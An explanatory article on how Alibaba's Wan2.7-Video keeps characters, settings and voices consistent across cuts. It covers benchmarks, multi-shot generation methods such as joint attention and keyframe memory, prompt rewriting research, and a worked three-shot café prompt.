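# Multi-shot and narrative consistency in Alibaba's Wan2.7-Video

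## What Wan2.7-Video is and what consistency across shots requires

Wan2.7-Video is a family of four AI models that generate and edit short videos, released by the Chinese technology company Alibaba in April 2026. A user supplies a written description, optionally with images, video or sound, and receives a clip 2 to 15 seconds long. Alibaba Cloud, in *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors*, described the release as a step from producing raw material to producing finished films. A finished film joins many shots, and its people, places and voices have to match from one shot to the next.

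### What has to survive a cut

A scene might have three lines of script. A woman in a red coat comes into a café out of the rain and greets the man behind the counter. She sits down at a table by the window. In close-up, she orders a coffee.

A film crew would shoot this from three camera positions and join the pieces at two points. The actress, the coat and the café all exist, so most of the matching takes care of itself. A video model has no actress. After each join it has to produce the woman again, from another distance and another angle, and the audience has to believe that she is the same person. Quite a lot has to come through both joins:

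- Her face. The close-up shows far more of it than the view from the door did, so the model has to add detail without contradicting anything already on screen.
- The coat, in the same red, with the same collar and buttons. It also has to stay on, unless the script has her take it off.
- The room. If the window was to the left of the counter when she came in, it should still be there when she sits down.
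- The light. A wet grey afternoon cannot turn into evening between the door and the chair.
- Her voice. The greeting and the order should come from one speaker.
- What has already happened. By the close-up she has come in, got wet and sat down, so her hair should be damp, and she should not greet the man a second time.

Each of the three views is a shot, meaning a stretch of video from one continuous camera view. A cut is where one shot ends and the next begins. Multi-shot generation means producing a video with two or more shots from a single request, rather than making each shot separately and joining them in editing software. For example, the sample prompt in the developer documentation of Qianwen AI, an Alibaba platform, fits five three-second shots into one 15-second clip. In it, a detective hurries through New York in the rain, enters an old building with his coat soaked, frowns at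 a distant siren, searches a corridor by torchlight and finds a clue.

Consistency across shots means that people, clothes, objects, places and voices stay recognisably the same after each cut. Drift is an unrequested change in any of them, and it happens because a written prompt leaves most of a face or a room unspecified. Judging drift requires the script as well as the pictures, because the script may call for a change. If it has a woman hang up her coat, a later close-up should show her without it.

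Narrative coherence is a separate requirement from consistency. It means that events follow one another across shots in the order and with the logic set out in the script. A clip can meet either requirement and fail the other. If the face, coat and room match perfectly but the third shot shows the woman walking in through the door again, the clip is consistent but incoherent. If instead a different woman in a similar coat sits down and orders, the events are in the right order but the clip is no longer consistent.

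*CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 test prompts for models that generate picture and sound together, 461 of them with two to nine shots. Each multi-shot prompt has an annotation specifying which people and sounds belong in which shot, and which identities must persist across the cuts. An evaluator can therefore check whether a sound occurs where the script put it, not just whether it occurs somewhere in the clip. The benchmark separately measures the stability of faces, whole subjects and backgrounds, and whether the right speaker delivers each line. None of its 18 measures isolates lighting, which matters if the café changes from afternoon to evening.

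Liu and colleagues illustrate failures such as a visual style that drifts during the clip, shots that do not form a sensible sequence, sounds that stray into a shot where nobody asked for them, and lines spoken by the wrong character. After running 12 models, they named keeping speaker identity consistent and events in place across shots among the main unsolved problems.

One of their measures is whether the clip contains the number of shots the prompt requested. This matters more than it may seem, because a model that ignored the script and held a single view for 15 seconds would have no cuts, so nothing could change from one shot to the next. High consistency therefore means little until someone has checked that the clip contains the requested shots.

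### The four models and where Alibaba offers them

The four models differ in what the user hands over at the start, and the café scene gives each of them something to do.

- Wan2.7-t2v (text-to-video) generates a clip from a written prompt, with optional audio. It could produce all three shots from the script alone.
- Wan2.7-i2v (image-to-video) starts from material that already exists. Alibaba Cloud's *图生视频2.7*, the Chinese guide to this model, lists three tasks: animating a given first frame, filling the gap between a given first and last frame, and continuing an existing clip. It would suit someone who already has a picture of the woman at the door.
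- Wan2.7-r2v (reference-to-video) generates a new clip whose characters, objects or voices come from supplied images, videos or audio. It is the natural choice if the woman has to match the heroine of an earlier scene.
- Wan2.7-videoedit changes an existing clip according to a written instruction, for instance to turn a coat that came out orange back to red.

Wan2.7-Video outputs video at 720p or 1080p. The 15-second limit does not apply everywhere. *Wan 2.7*, a help page from the reseller Artlist, lists a maximum of 15 seconds for text-to-video and image-to-video but only 10 for reference-to-video and editing. Even at 15 seconds per clip, a one-minute scene takes at least four clips, so drift can occur both at the cuts within a clip and at the joins between clips.

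Sources differ by a few days on the launch date. The earliest dated report appeared in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily on 3 April 2026, and the paper links to it from a later story, 叶 (2026), *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测*. Runpod, which rents out computing power for AI, gives 7 April. Manila Bulletin's *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026) appeared on 9 April. The English announcement probably came some days after the Chinese one.

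Alibaba offers the models through Model Studio, its cloud service for developers, and on the official Wan website, and has announced their integration into its Qwen app. Other companies pass requests on to the same models. Cloudflare's *Wan 2.7 I2V* covers the image-to-video model, and Vercel's *Wan v2.7 Text-to-Video* covers the text-to-video model. The models are priced by the second. In August 2026, the reseller Atlas Cloud quoted $0.75 for five seconds of text-to-video at 1080p in its article *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026). At that rate, a 15-second scene costs $2.25 per attempt, and a scene that drifts has to be generated again.

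### Whether the weights are public

A model's weights are the learned numbers needed to run it on one's own machine. Access to them matters for consistency because users can then train the model further on pictures of one character, rather than having to guide it with only prompts and reference material.

Some web pages wrongly call Wan2.7 open. Cliprise's *Wan 2.7 Video Suite Is Here* (2026) says all four models are released under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. An unofficial site's page, *About Wan 2.7*, says the weights are on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models.

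Alibaba's launch text directs users only to hosted services and mentions no download. Its public repositories don't include Wan2.7 either. In June 2026 Alibaba Cloud had four repositories on its GitHub page for Wan. By 20 August it had six, which Atlas Cloud listed as Wan2.1, Wan2.2, two specialised models for animation and dance, a set of tools for AI agents, and a copy of a general software library. On the same day Alibaba's Hugging Face page held 27 models, none with a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access, so it benefits if the weights are unavailable, but it published screenshots and anyone can repeat the check. Runpod would benefit if the weights were available, because it earns money when people run downloaded models on rented machines, but it also found none for Wan 2.5, 2.6 or 2.7.

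Researchers also treat Wan2.7 as a closed commercial model. *MSAVBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-shot video with sound, lists Wan2.7's text-to-video model and Wan's reference-to-video model among the closed-source commercial systems. *VGI-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning in video models, uses Wan2.2 as its open Wan model and lists a price per second for Wan2.7.

The mistake is easy to make because Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 were released under Apache 2.0, and later models have kept the Wan name. Alibaba also still releases the weights of some narrower models. In August 2026 it published those of Wan-AI's *Wan-Animate-2*, which animates a character by copying the movements in a reference video. But Wan2.2, released in July 2025, is still the latest general-purpose model that anyone outside Alibaba can download.

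### Alibaba's claim

Wan2.7 was the newest general-purpose video model in Alibaba's Wan series for about four months. Its predecessor, Wan2.6, dates from 17 December 2025, according to Product Hunt's *Wan 2.2* page. Wan3.0 entered public testing on 6 August 2026 with clips of up to 30 seconds, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026), and Atlas Cloud described it as live as of 24 August. HappyWan followed on 8 December. It generates up to 45 seconds at a time and accepts up to 70 reference inputs, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026). In its introduction to HappyWan, reprinted in IT之家's *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan* (2026), Alibaba acknowledges that spatial consistency and the positions of characters across cuts still have room for improvement.

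Eight months before that concession, Alibaba wrote that Wan2.7-Video "addresses critical gaps in narrative coherence and multi-shot consistency". The launch text includes no test set, score, failure rate or comparison with another video model to support this claim. The only testing it mentions is of the image generator Wan2.7-Image, which Alibaba says beat rivals in blind human tests, again without giving figures.

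Alibaba Cloud lists features rather than results. It says the models can keep up to five characters distinct, each with their own face and voice. They can also follow a story laid out in a multi-panel image and expand one prompt into a whole storyboard. The developer documentation supports some of these claims by explaining how to request several shots and supply references. This is evidence of what users can request, but documentation cannot establish how often a character remains the same person from the first shot to the third.

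The claim is also comparative, because addressing a gap means doing better than what came before. Multi-shot generation already existed in April 2026. In January, Alibaba Cloud documented it as a feature of Wan2.6, then the only Wan text-to-video model to have it. Later Qianwen AI documentation describes the feature in the same words for Wan2.6 and Wan2.7, as several shots with a consistent subject. A Wan2.7 clip in which the coat stays red is therefore weak support for Alibaba's claim. Stronger support would come from giving the same scripts to Wan2.7, Wan2.6 and competing models, and scoring consistency and coherence separately.

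## How video models keep a character and a scene the same across cuts

The woman in the café will look the same after a cut only if the model generates the later frames using information about how she looked before. Researchers have published three ways to pass on that information, and each tends to fail differently. Alibaba has not disclosed which of them Wan2.7 uses, though its other models give some clues.

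### How a model makes one clip

Most current video generators are diffusion transformers. A diffusion transformer doesn't draw a clip frame by frame. It starts with random noise over the whole length of the clip and removes the noise gradually, in all frames at once. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MultiShotMaster*, build on a small model of this kind, with about one billion parameters. It works like this:

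1. A compression network called an autoencoder provides a compact form of video, in which a small grid of numbers stands for a much larger block of pixels. The pieces of this grid are tokens. Each token covers a small patch of the picture over a few frames.
2. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that feed into every later step.
3. The model fills the grid with noise and removes it in 50 steps.
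4. The autoencoder expands the clean grid into frames.

To learn the third step, the model trains on real videos mixed with known amounts of noise:

z(τ) = (1 − τ) · z(0) + τ · ε

Here z(0) is the compressed video, ε is pure noise, and τ runs from 0 to 1. At τ = 0.8 the mixture is four-fifths noise. The model learns to predict the direction ε − z(0), which leads from the video to the noise. To generate a clip, it starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and follows its predicted direction backwards.

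Inside each step, an operation called attention links the tokens. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. This way, a token on the woman's sleeve in the last frame can take its red from her sleeve in the first.

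Attention also requires each token's position, which is usually encoded with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on frame number, row and column. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their positions matters, and tokens close together tend to get more weight. This keeps a coat looking the same from one frame to the next, but it also makes cuts harder to generate.

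### Why two clips from the same words differ

The prompt "a woman in a red coat" fits millions of faces and many coats. Each run starts from different noise, and as the model removes that noise, the clip settles on one of those women. A second run with the same prompt settles on another. The second run has no access to the first clip's tokens, so nothing makes the two women match. Luo, Li and colleagues, who presented the *FilmWeaver* method at the AAAI conference in 2026, also argue that text is too coarse to keep separately generated shots consistent.

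Reference pictures limit how a model can draw a character or setting, but details can still change between shots. Wang and colleagues gave pictures of characters and backgrounds to two reference-to-video models, Phantom and VACE, and ran them once per shot. VACE is an Alibaba model that Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrated on Wan2.1 in *VACE*. In one result, a woman's clothes changed between the first shot and the third. VACE scored 0.273 and Phantom 0.279 for similarity of the setting across shots, against 0.472 for MultiShotMaster, which makes all the shots together. The gap was much smaller for similarity of the characters, where VACE scored 0.468 and Phantom 0.462, against 0.495 for MultiShotMaster. Phantom and VACE ran on a different base model from MultiShotMaster, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that reference pictures keep characters more consistent than settings.

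Asking an ordinary model for several shots in one clip doesn't solve the problem either. *HoloCine* (2025) reports that Wan2.2, given a prompt for five shots, produced a single static one. In *CineWeaver*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of failure to the mechanism that makes a shot smooth. Neighbouring frames draw heavily on each other, so the shot continues past the point where the cut should come. A multi-shot method has to weaken that link at the cut while keeping the woman's face the same.

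### Keyframes and memory

One remedy is to generate each shot separately from a still image. An image generator draws the stills as a matching set, one per shot, such as the same woman at the door, at the table, and in close-up. An image-to-video model then animates each still. This works with existing models, and a user can discard a bad still before paying for any video.

*Mise-en-Video* (2026) notes, however, that using stills this way guarantees consistency only across the initial frames. Wang and colleagues add that a few stills cannot cover characters who appear briefly or parts of the scene outside the picture. If the close-up opens on the woman's face and the camera then pans to the window, the model has to generate the window without a reference.

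Test results fit this account. In *HoloCine*'s comparison, a keyframe pipeline of StoryDiffusion and Wan2.2 matched characters fairly well from shot to shot, but the match got worse as the clips played. The pipeline scored 0.736 for similarity between shots of the same character, only a little below HoloCine's 0.751. For keeping the subject stable within shots, it scored 0.849 against HoloCine's 0.945.

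FilmWeaver instead makes the shots in order and gives the model two stores of earlier frames. The first holds the latest frames of the current shot, with older frames compressed more heavily, to keep motion smooth. The second holds keyframes from previous shots. At a cut, the method empties the first store and fills the second with the earlier frames that best match the new prompt, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. For the close-up in the café, the selected frames should include one that shows the woman's face.

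This approach sets no fixed limit on the number of shots, and a user can watch one shot before asking for the next. However, each new shot depends on the stored frames, so if the selection misses a useful frame, the new shot loses the details in it. Luo and colleagues also found that the model relied too heavily on the stored frames, a problem they call "copy-paste", and that its videos moved less and followed the prompt less closely as a result. To counter this, they added irrelevant frames to the memory and noise to the stored frames during training.

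When a model generates video in sequence, each new piece also inherits the flaws of the pieces before it. *HoloCine* lists this build-up of errors among the main weaknesses of piece-by-piece generation. The first shot is also finished before the third exists, so the model cannot use the third to correct it. For long videos, Huang and colleagues use a simpler memory, in which every separately made segment draws on the same stored "anchor" tokens.

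### Making all the shots together

Joint generation puts the tokens of every shot into one grid and removes the noise from all of them together. At each step, the model can use a shot of a character at a door when generating a close-up of that character, and vice versa, so it forms one face for the whole scene.

*HoloCine* tests how much these links matter by blocking attention between shots. Similarity between shots of the same character fell from 0.7225 to 0.6761, and an old man's identity changed drastically from shot to shot. Cut accuracy barely fell, from 0.974 to 0.968. The links evidently help keep the character consistent but are not what produces the cuts.

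In MultiShotMaster, the cuts come from the position encoding. Wang and colleagues compute the queries of shot number i as

Q_i = RoPE((t + iφ) · f, h · f, w · f) ⊙ Q̃_i

and the keys in the same way. Q̃_i is the query before rotation, and ⊙ stands for applying the rotation. The frame number is t, the row and column are h and w, and f is a list of rotation speeds. The new part is iφ, an extra shift that grows by φ = 0.5 with every cut.

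Suppose the café scene has three shots, each five frames long in compressed form. The frames of the first shot have time positions 0 to 4, those of the second 5.5 to 9.5, and those of the third 11 to 15. Neighbouring frames are one step apart within a shot and 1.5 steps apart across a cut. The shots stay in order and can still exchange information, and the shift doesn't increase the model's size. During fine-tuning, the model learns to treat the extra half step as a cut. A user can then choose the number of shots and the length of each.

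CineWeaver gets cuts from a model without further training, which requires stronger measures. It inserts whole dummy frames between shots to add distance, but excludes them from attention. It also lets the first few frames of each shot use information only from that shot.

Reference pictures enter MultiShotMaster through the same attention. The autoencoder compresses each picture, and the method appends the resulting tokens to the noisy tokens of the video. The reference tokens contain no noise, so they are a clean source for the noisy ones to draw on. To control where a character appears, the user specifies a box in a particular frame. The reference tokens then get positions inside that box:

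h_ref = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) / H · j, for j = 0 to H − 1

H is the number of token rows in the reference picture, and y₁ and y₂ are the top and bottom of the box. A picture with 24 rows, placed in a box from row 4 to row 16, gets the row positions 4, 4.5, 5 and so on up to 15.5. Columns work the same way. Because attention is stronger between nearby tokens, the picture mostly influences the area inside the box.

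For a character who moves, the method makes several copies of the character's tokens, gives each copy a different box and frame, and averages the copies after attention. A background picture takes the position of the whole first frame of its shot. A mask lets each shot attend to all the video tokens but only its own reference pictures, so the picture of the man behind the counter doesn't affect the close-up of the woman.

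The supplement to *MultiShotMaster* reports the effect of removing these parts one at a time. With the shift at the cuts, the gap between the requested and actual transition points fell from 4.68 frames to 1.72, or about a tenth of a second at the model's 15 frames per second. Narrative coherence, scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 from sampled frames, rose from 0.645 to 0.695.

The shift hardly changed consistency. Subject similarity rose from 0.486 to 0.491, while scene similarity fell from 0.455 to 0.447. According to the supplement, scene similarity was higher without the shift because cuts were missing.

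Removing parts of the reference system did more damage. Higher is better in every column:

| Version | Narrative coherence | Subject matches reference | Background matches reference | Subject is in the requested box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.825 | 0.493 | 0.456 | 0.594 |
| One copy picked at random instead of averaging | 0.796 | 0.482 | 0.452 | 0.557 |
| No mask | 0.787 | 0.468 | 0.414 | 0.561 |
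| No positions taken from boxes | 0.761 | 0.425 | 0.363 | Not supported |

Position matters most here, and a picture of the right woman helps much less if the model isn't told where in the scene she belongs. The test set has only 90 reference cases, so the smallest differences, such as 0.452 against 0.456, could be due to chance.

Training in stages also improved consistency. When the model learned to generate multiple shots and use reference pictures at the same time, it scored 0.464 for subject similarity across shots and 0.415 for scene similarity. The scores rose to 0.495 and 0.472 when the researchers trained it first with references on 300,000 single-shot videos, then on 235,000 multi-shot examples, and finally with errors on the subjects counted double. The last stage was meant to improve the subjects, but it improved the scenes more.

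A model that keeps appearance this consistent across cuts can also preserve it when an event should have changed it. *HoloCine* shows an empty glass in one shot, water pouring into it in the next, and the glass empty again in the third. In the café, the same failure would give the woman dry hair in the close-up.

### Why joint attention gets expensive

Joint generation compares every token with every other token, so the work grows with the square of the length. Suppose a five-second shot takes 10,000 tokens. Three shots generated separately need 3 × 10,000², or 300 million comparisons. A joint run over the same 15 seconds has 30,000 tokens and needs 900 million. A one-minute joint run needs 14.4 billion, which is 16 times as many as the 15-second run for four times the length. The model repeats these comparisons in each layer at every denoising step.

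HoloCine cuts the cost by using full attention only within shots. Between shots, each token sees just a short summary of the others, such as the tokens of each shot's first frame. For N shots of L tokens, with S summary tokens per shot, the number of comparisons is about N × (L² + L × N × S). With a summary of 500 tokens per shot, the example comes out as follows:

| Length | Separate shots | Full joint attention | HoloCine's method |
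|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds, 3 shots | 0.3 billion | 0.9 billion | 0.35 billion |
| 30 seconds, 6 shots | 0.6 billion | 3.6 billion | 0.78 billion |
| 60 seconds, 12 shots | 1.2 billion | 14.4 billion | 1.92 billion |

HoloCine was almost as consistent with summaries as with full attention, scoring 0.7225 against 0.7231. Using summaries makes it feasible to generate a minute of video jointly, though the computation is still heavy, and training took 128 high-end Nvidia processors. Luo and colleagues point out that shots in one sequence must also share its length, so adding more shots makes each one shorter.

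### What Alibaba has disclosed about Wan2.7

In its launch text, Alibaba Cloud says very little about how Wan2.7-Video keeps a character and a scene the same across cuts. It describes a "novel end-to-end architecture" and says the model was "trained on aligned video edits", but both phrases come from one sentence about changing the content of a video with written instructions and reference images. "Aligned video edits" probably means pairs of clips that match except for the edit, such as the same walk in an orange coat and in a red one. If so, it would explain the editing model better than it explains consistency across cuts. "End-to-end" usually means one system trained as a whole, which would suggest that the model isn't a chain of separate keyframe and animation models, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't define the term in the launch text.

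Alibaba does not appear to have published a technical report on Wan2.7-Video. *VPA-Guard* (2026), a security benchmark that includes the model, cites Alibaba Cloud's community blog as its source for it. Team Wan's March 2025 paper, *Wan*, describes the earlier open models and does not cover later changes. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos* reported that Wan2.5-Preview also launched without a technical report, and that it handled text, images, video and sound in a single architecture.

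Other websites supply the missing details. PonPon's *WAN 2.7: What Creators Need to Know* describes a 27-billion-parameter "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each input. Its list of technical details gives no source and repeats the mistake about the Apache 2.0 licence, so the parameter count deserves little trust.

Wan2.7 is very likely a diffusion transformer, because Wan2.2 is one and *WanPE* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prompt rewriting largely from Alibaba's Wan team, uses the same term for the generator in Wan3.0. *WanPE* also says that Wan3.0's generator was trained on real videos with captions based on the footage, and the captions it describes give a timed account of each shot. Wan2.7 may have learned to cut from similar captions, since it accepts prompts with timed shots, but this is a weaker inference because the captions could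 be new in Wan3.0.

The most closely related model with a published design is Wan2.7-Image, which Alibaba released days before the video models. Its technical report, *Wan-Image* (2026), describes how it makes a series of up to 12 matching pictures. Attention runs in both directions across all the pictures to keep identity and style the same. When the user supplies a picture to edit, the model receives that picture's clean tokens, marked as containing no noise, alongside the noisy ones. Joint multi-shot generation uses the same basic ideas, and Wan2.7-Image and Wan2.7-Video came from the same team in the same month. Wan2.7-Video plausibly links its shots this way, but this is an inference from a model that makes still images. Even for stills, the pass rate for series in Alibaba's own human evaluation was only around 80%.

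The 15-second limit would also fit joint generation, because the computation it needs rises quickly with video length, but Alibaba could have set the limit for other reasons. It is harder to guess how Wan2.7 keeps a voice the same across a cut, because MultiShotMaster, FilmWeaver, CineWeaver and HoloCine all generate video without sound.

Each new request presumably starts from fresh noise, as in other diffusion models. If so, the model can recreate the woman from the first clip in the second only from what the user supplies, which can be a description, a frame, the clip itself, or a picture and a recording of her voice.

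## Turning a script into a clip with several shots

In text-to-video mode, Wan2.7 generates the café scene from only a written prompt and an optional sound file. The cuts, the order of events and the woman's appearance all depend on the prompt's wording.

### What controls the number of shots

Companies that resell access to Wan2.7 disagree about how to request several shots. Runware's *Wan2.7* lists a shotType setting with two options, a continuous shot (the default) or multiple shots. Vercel says the wording of the prompt controls the cuts.

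Alibaba Cloud's *Wan2.7-T2V API Reference*, the manual for programmers who send requests to the model, supports Vercel, stating that setting shot_type has no effect. The setting did matter in Wan2.6, for which Alibaba Cloud told users to set it to "multi" and keep prompt rewriting on. Runware may have carried it over from the older model. Runware's sample request describes five timed parts with cuts between them and leaves shot_type at its default.

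To get several shots, a user writes "Generate a multi-shot video" or describes the shots with time ranges. To get one continuous view, the user writes "Generate a single-shot video". If the prompt contains no such instruction, the model determines the number of shots from the content.

Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation prompt guide* lists "clean single shot" as a camera term for a picture with one person in it. Using that phrase in a three-shot prompt may produce a clip with no cuts. "Close-up of the woman alone" is safer.

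These settings also affect how much of a script reaches the screen:

| Setting | Values | Effect on a multi-shot clip |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Up to 5,000 characters, counting each letter or Chinese character as one | The service cuts off the excess, so an overlong prompt loses its last shots |
| Duration | Whole seconds from 2 to 15, with a default of 5 | A 15-second script sent without this setting gets five seconds |
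| Audio file | WAV or MP3, 2 to 30 seconds, up to 15 MB | The service discards sound beyond the end of the clip, and a short file leaves the remainder silent |
| Prompt rewriting | On by default | A language model may change the shot list before generation |
| Seed | A whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647, random if the user gives none | A fixed seed makes two attempts easier to compare |

Qianwen AI lists a prompt limit of 1,500 characters for Wan2.6. If the user doesn't supply an audio file, Wan2.7 generates music, sound effects or voices to match the video.

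### From script to prompt

1. **Reduce the script to events.** An event is something a camera can show or a microphone can record. The café script has four: the woman comes in, greets the man, sits down and orders. A line such as "she has had a terrible day" has to become an expression or an action, or go.

2. **Divide the seconds among the shots.** Acting out each event with a stopwatch gives a usable estimate. Ordinary English speech runs at about two and a half words a second, so a seven-word line needs about three seconds, plus a moment on either side. The user has to settle the total too. 爱范儿's *Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学* (2026) describes a function in the later Wan3.0 that recommends a length to suit the prompt, but Wan2.7's text-to-video settings include no equivalent.

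3. **Describe each recurring person and place in identical words.** If the first shot has "a long red wool coat" and the third has "a scarlet jacket", the model has a reason to draw two garments. This advice follows from how video models use text. Alibaba's documentation doesn't include it, and its sample prompts usually shorten a description to something like "the detective" after the first shot.

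4. **Write the shots.** Alibaba's formula is an overall description, followed by a number, a time range and the content for each shot. In the prompt guide's example the ranges are 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 seconds, which leaves gaps. The API reference uses 0–3, 3–6 and so on, which assigns every second to a shot. Each shot also needs a size, such as wide (the whole room), medium (roughly from the waist up) or close-up (the face), and a camera instruction such as "fixed camera" or "camera pushes in". Alibaba made the sample clips for this camera vocabulary with Wan2.2, so they illustrate the terms without showing how reliably Wan2.7 follows them.

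5. **Choose whether to have the prompt rewritten.** Rewriting helps most when the prompt is short. With a finished shot list it can also undo decisions the user has already made.

6. **Generate a draft.** Resolution affects the price, so 720p makes sense for drafts. A request usually takes one to five minutes, and the download link expires after 24 hours.

7. **Compare seeds.** A seed is the number from which the service derives its random starting noise. Several seeds with one unchanged prompt show whether a fault comes from the wording or from chance. If the second cut is missing in all four attempts, the prompt needs work; if it is missing in one, another seed will do.

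Alibaba Cloud warns that reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same clip. Runware, which can return up to four results with different seeds from one request, notes that prompt rewriting affects reproducibility, presumably because the language model can write a different plan each time. WaveSpeedAI's *Alibaba Wan 2.7 Text To Video* recommends keeping a good seed while changing the resolution or duration, but either change probably alters the shape of the starting noise, so the woman may not stay the same.

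吕 (2026), in *上海交大推出世界叙事模型，沪上影视工业锚定技术话语权*, reported that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University counted 20 to 50 generations for one acceptable shot when professionals used mainstream video models. The figure isn't specific to Wan2.7, and the team was launching a tool meant to reduce it.

### Prompt rewriting and the "narrative engine"

In its launch text, Alibaba Cloud says Wan2.7-Video has a "narrative engine" that turns simple inputs into "dramatic, interlocking storylines", and that one prompt can produce a complete storyboard. Alibaba Cloud doesn't explain how the engine works, but two documented features would produce this result. A language model rewrites the prompt, and the video model chooses between one shot and several when the prompt doesn't specify. "Narrative engine" is probably a marketing name for the two features together.

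A director normally approves a storyboard before filming, but here the user gets a finished clip. Given the prompt "a woman comes into a café out of the rain and orders a coffee", the system chooses the number of shots, the camera positions and perhaps the dialogue. The response contains the video link and the original prompt but not the rewritten version, so the user cannot check or correct the system's plan.

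The fullest public account of prompt rewriting at Alibaba is the September 2026 paper on WanPE by Zhu and colleagues. WanPE is a language model that turns a request into a plan with an overall summary and timed shots. Its largest version has 397 billion parameters. The usual way to train such a model is to take short requests and have another model expand them. Zhu and colleagues worked backwards from real footage:

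1. They collected about 1.05 million video clips of up to 30 seconds.
2. A captioning model described each clip as a summary followed by timed shots, with camera work, action, light, dialogue and sound.
3. GPT-5.4 read each description and wrote a request that a user might plausibly have made for that clip, imitating five examples drawn from a pool of 2,000 human-written requests.
4. WanPE learned to produce the description from the request.

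The plans therefore resemble the captions the video generator was trained on. They also describe sequences that somebody filmed and edited, so the timing is at least possible.

Training on captions alone left WanPE careless about the user's instructions. In a second stage, it wrote several plans for each of about 15,000 prompts, and another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored each plan from 0 to 100. The scorer deducted points for missing requirements, lines given to the wrong speaker, events in the wrong order and contradictions between shots. Training then favoured plans that scored above the average for their own prompt:

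A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is a plan's score and A is how strongly training encourages or discourages that plan. If three plans score 60, 80 and 100, their values of A are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This stage raised the largest model's average score for keeping to the request from 75.5 to 97.6, this time with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The share of plans counted as failures fell from 36.9% to 2.8%.

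The test set contains 249 requests written by people, for clips of 5, 10, 15 or 30 seconds. Some give only an idea, some tell a sequence of events, and some specify every shot. Sixty experts in film disciplines compared pairs of videos without knowing which system had made them, and could also answer that both were good or both were poor. The preference score is

S = 100 × (wins + ½ × "both good") / comparisons

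All the videos in this table come from Wan3.0's generator:

| Requests | Original request | Rewritten by WanPE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 46.08 | 56.74 | 10.66 |
| 10 seconds | 33.63 | 49.91 | 16.28 |
| 15 seconds | 30.59 | 49.43 | 18.84 |
| 30 seconds | 9.38 | 60.24 | 50.86 |
| Idea only (5–15 seconds) | 33.89 | 52.44 | 18.55 |
| Sequence of events (5–15 seconds) | 32.29 | 49.26 | 16.97 |
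| Every shot specified (5–15 seconds) | 35.87 | 49.32 | 13.45 |

The scores in the 30-second row aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from a separate contest in which the only other competitor was ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. The last row is the most useful for someone with a finished script, because it shows that rewriting helped even when the request already specified every shot, though less than it helped a bare idea.

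A rewriter can evidently produce a clip that film experts prefer while dropping something the writer wanted. Before the second training stage, WanPE's plans scored 75.5 for keeping to the request, against 90.7 for plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a carefully tuned instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave these scores and may be biased towards its own plans, but the gap is wide. The experts still preferred the videos made from WanPE's plans, by 49.86 to 39.49.

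A summary followed by timed shots probably suits Wan2.7 too. WanPE's plans have this structure, as does Alibaba's formula for Wan2.7, and the plans also worked with generators from other companies. After GPT-5.4 converted them to the right format, they scored 35.56 on LTX-2.5, compared with 21.11 for its built-in rewriter, and 41.09 on MiniMax-H3, compared with 35.92 for its built-in rewriter.

The size of the paper's gains doesn't apply to Wan2.7. Alibaba hasn't said which language model rewrites prompts for Wan2.7, but it is unlikely to be the paper's WanPE, whose training used videos from Wan3.0. For Wan2.7, Alibaba Cloud claims a significant improvement only for short prompts.

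With a full shot list, it makes sense to start with rewriting off, then turn it on for one run with the same seed. Users who want a plan they can read can give the prompt guide's formulas to a language model such as qwen3.6-plus as standing instructions, as the guide suggests. They can then correct the resulting text and submit it with rewriting off.

### The café scene in three shots

This prompt covers the whole scene in about 1,300 characters, roughly a quarter of the limit:

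> Generate a multi-shot video of three shots joined by hard cuts. In a quiet, realistic scene, a woman shelters from the rain in a café and orders a coffee. The café has green tiled walls, a dark wooden counter and one large window. It is late on a rainy afternoon, and the light is soft and grey.
>
> Shot 1 [0–5 s] Wide shot, fixed camera. A woman of about 40 with short black hair and a long red wool coat with black buttons comes in through the café door. Her hair is damp. She stops at the dark wooden counter and says to a grey-haired man in a green apron, in a warm, low voice: "Good afternoon." He nods.
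>
> Shot 2 [5–9 s] Hard cut to a medium shot, fixed camera. The woman of about 40 with short black hair and a long red wool coat with black buttons sits down at a table beside the large window. Her hair is damp and she keeps her coat on. Nobody speaks.
>
> Shot 3 [9–15 s] Hard cut to a close-up, fixed camera. The woman of about 40 with short black hair and a long red wool coat with black buttons is sitting at the table beside the large window. Her hair is damp. She looks up and says in the same warm, low voice, at a moderate speed: "Could I have a black coffee, please?" Then she waits.
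>
> Rain on the window and quiet café sounds are heard throughout. There is no background music and no other dialogue.

The parts do different jobs:

- The opening sentence requests the cuts, since there is no switch for them. The room and the light come next because they apply to every shot.
- The time ranges add up to 15 seconds, and the duration setting has to match. The third shot is the longest because it contains the longest line: about three seconds of speech, with time to look up before it and wait after it.
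- Repeating the woman's description makes clumsy prose, but it leaves no doubt about who is in each shot.
- "Her hair is damp" carries a consequence of the rain through both cuts. Without it, the close-up could show her dry.
- In the third shot she "is sitting". If the prompt had "sits down" again, the model might repeat the action.
- Every cut changes the shot size, which makes a missing cut easy to spot. The fixed camera discourages the model from zooming in from the table to her face where the second cut belongs.
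- Both lines of speech have the same voice description. Alibaba's formula for voices also has places for emotion and accent, which a longer scene might need.
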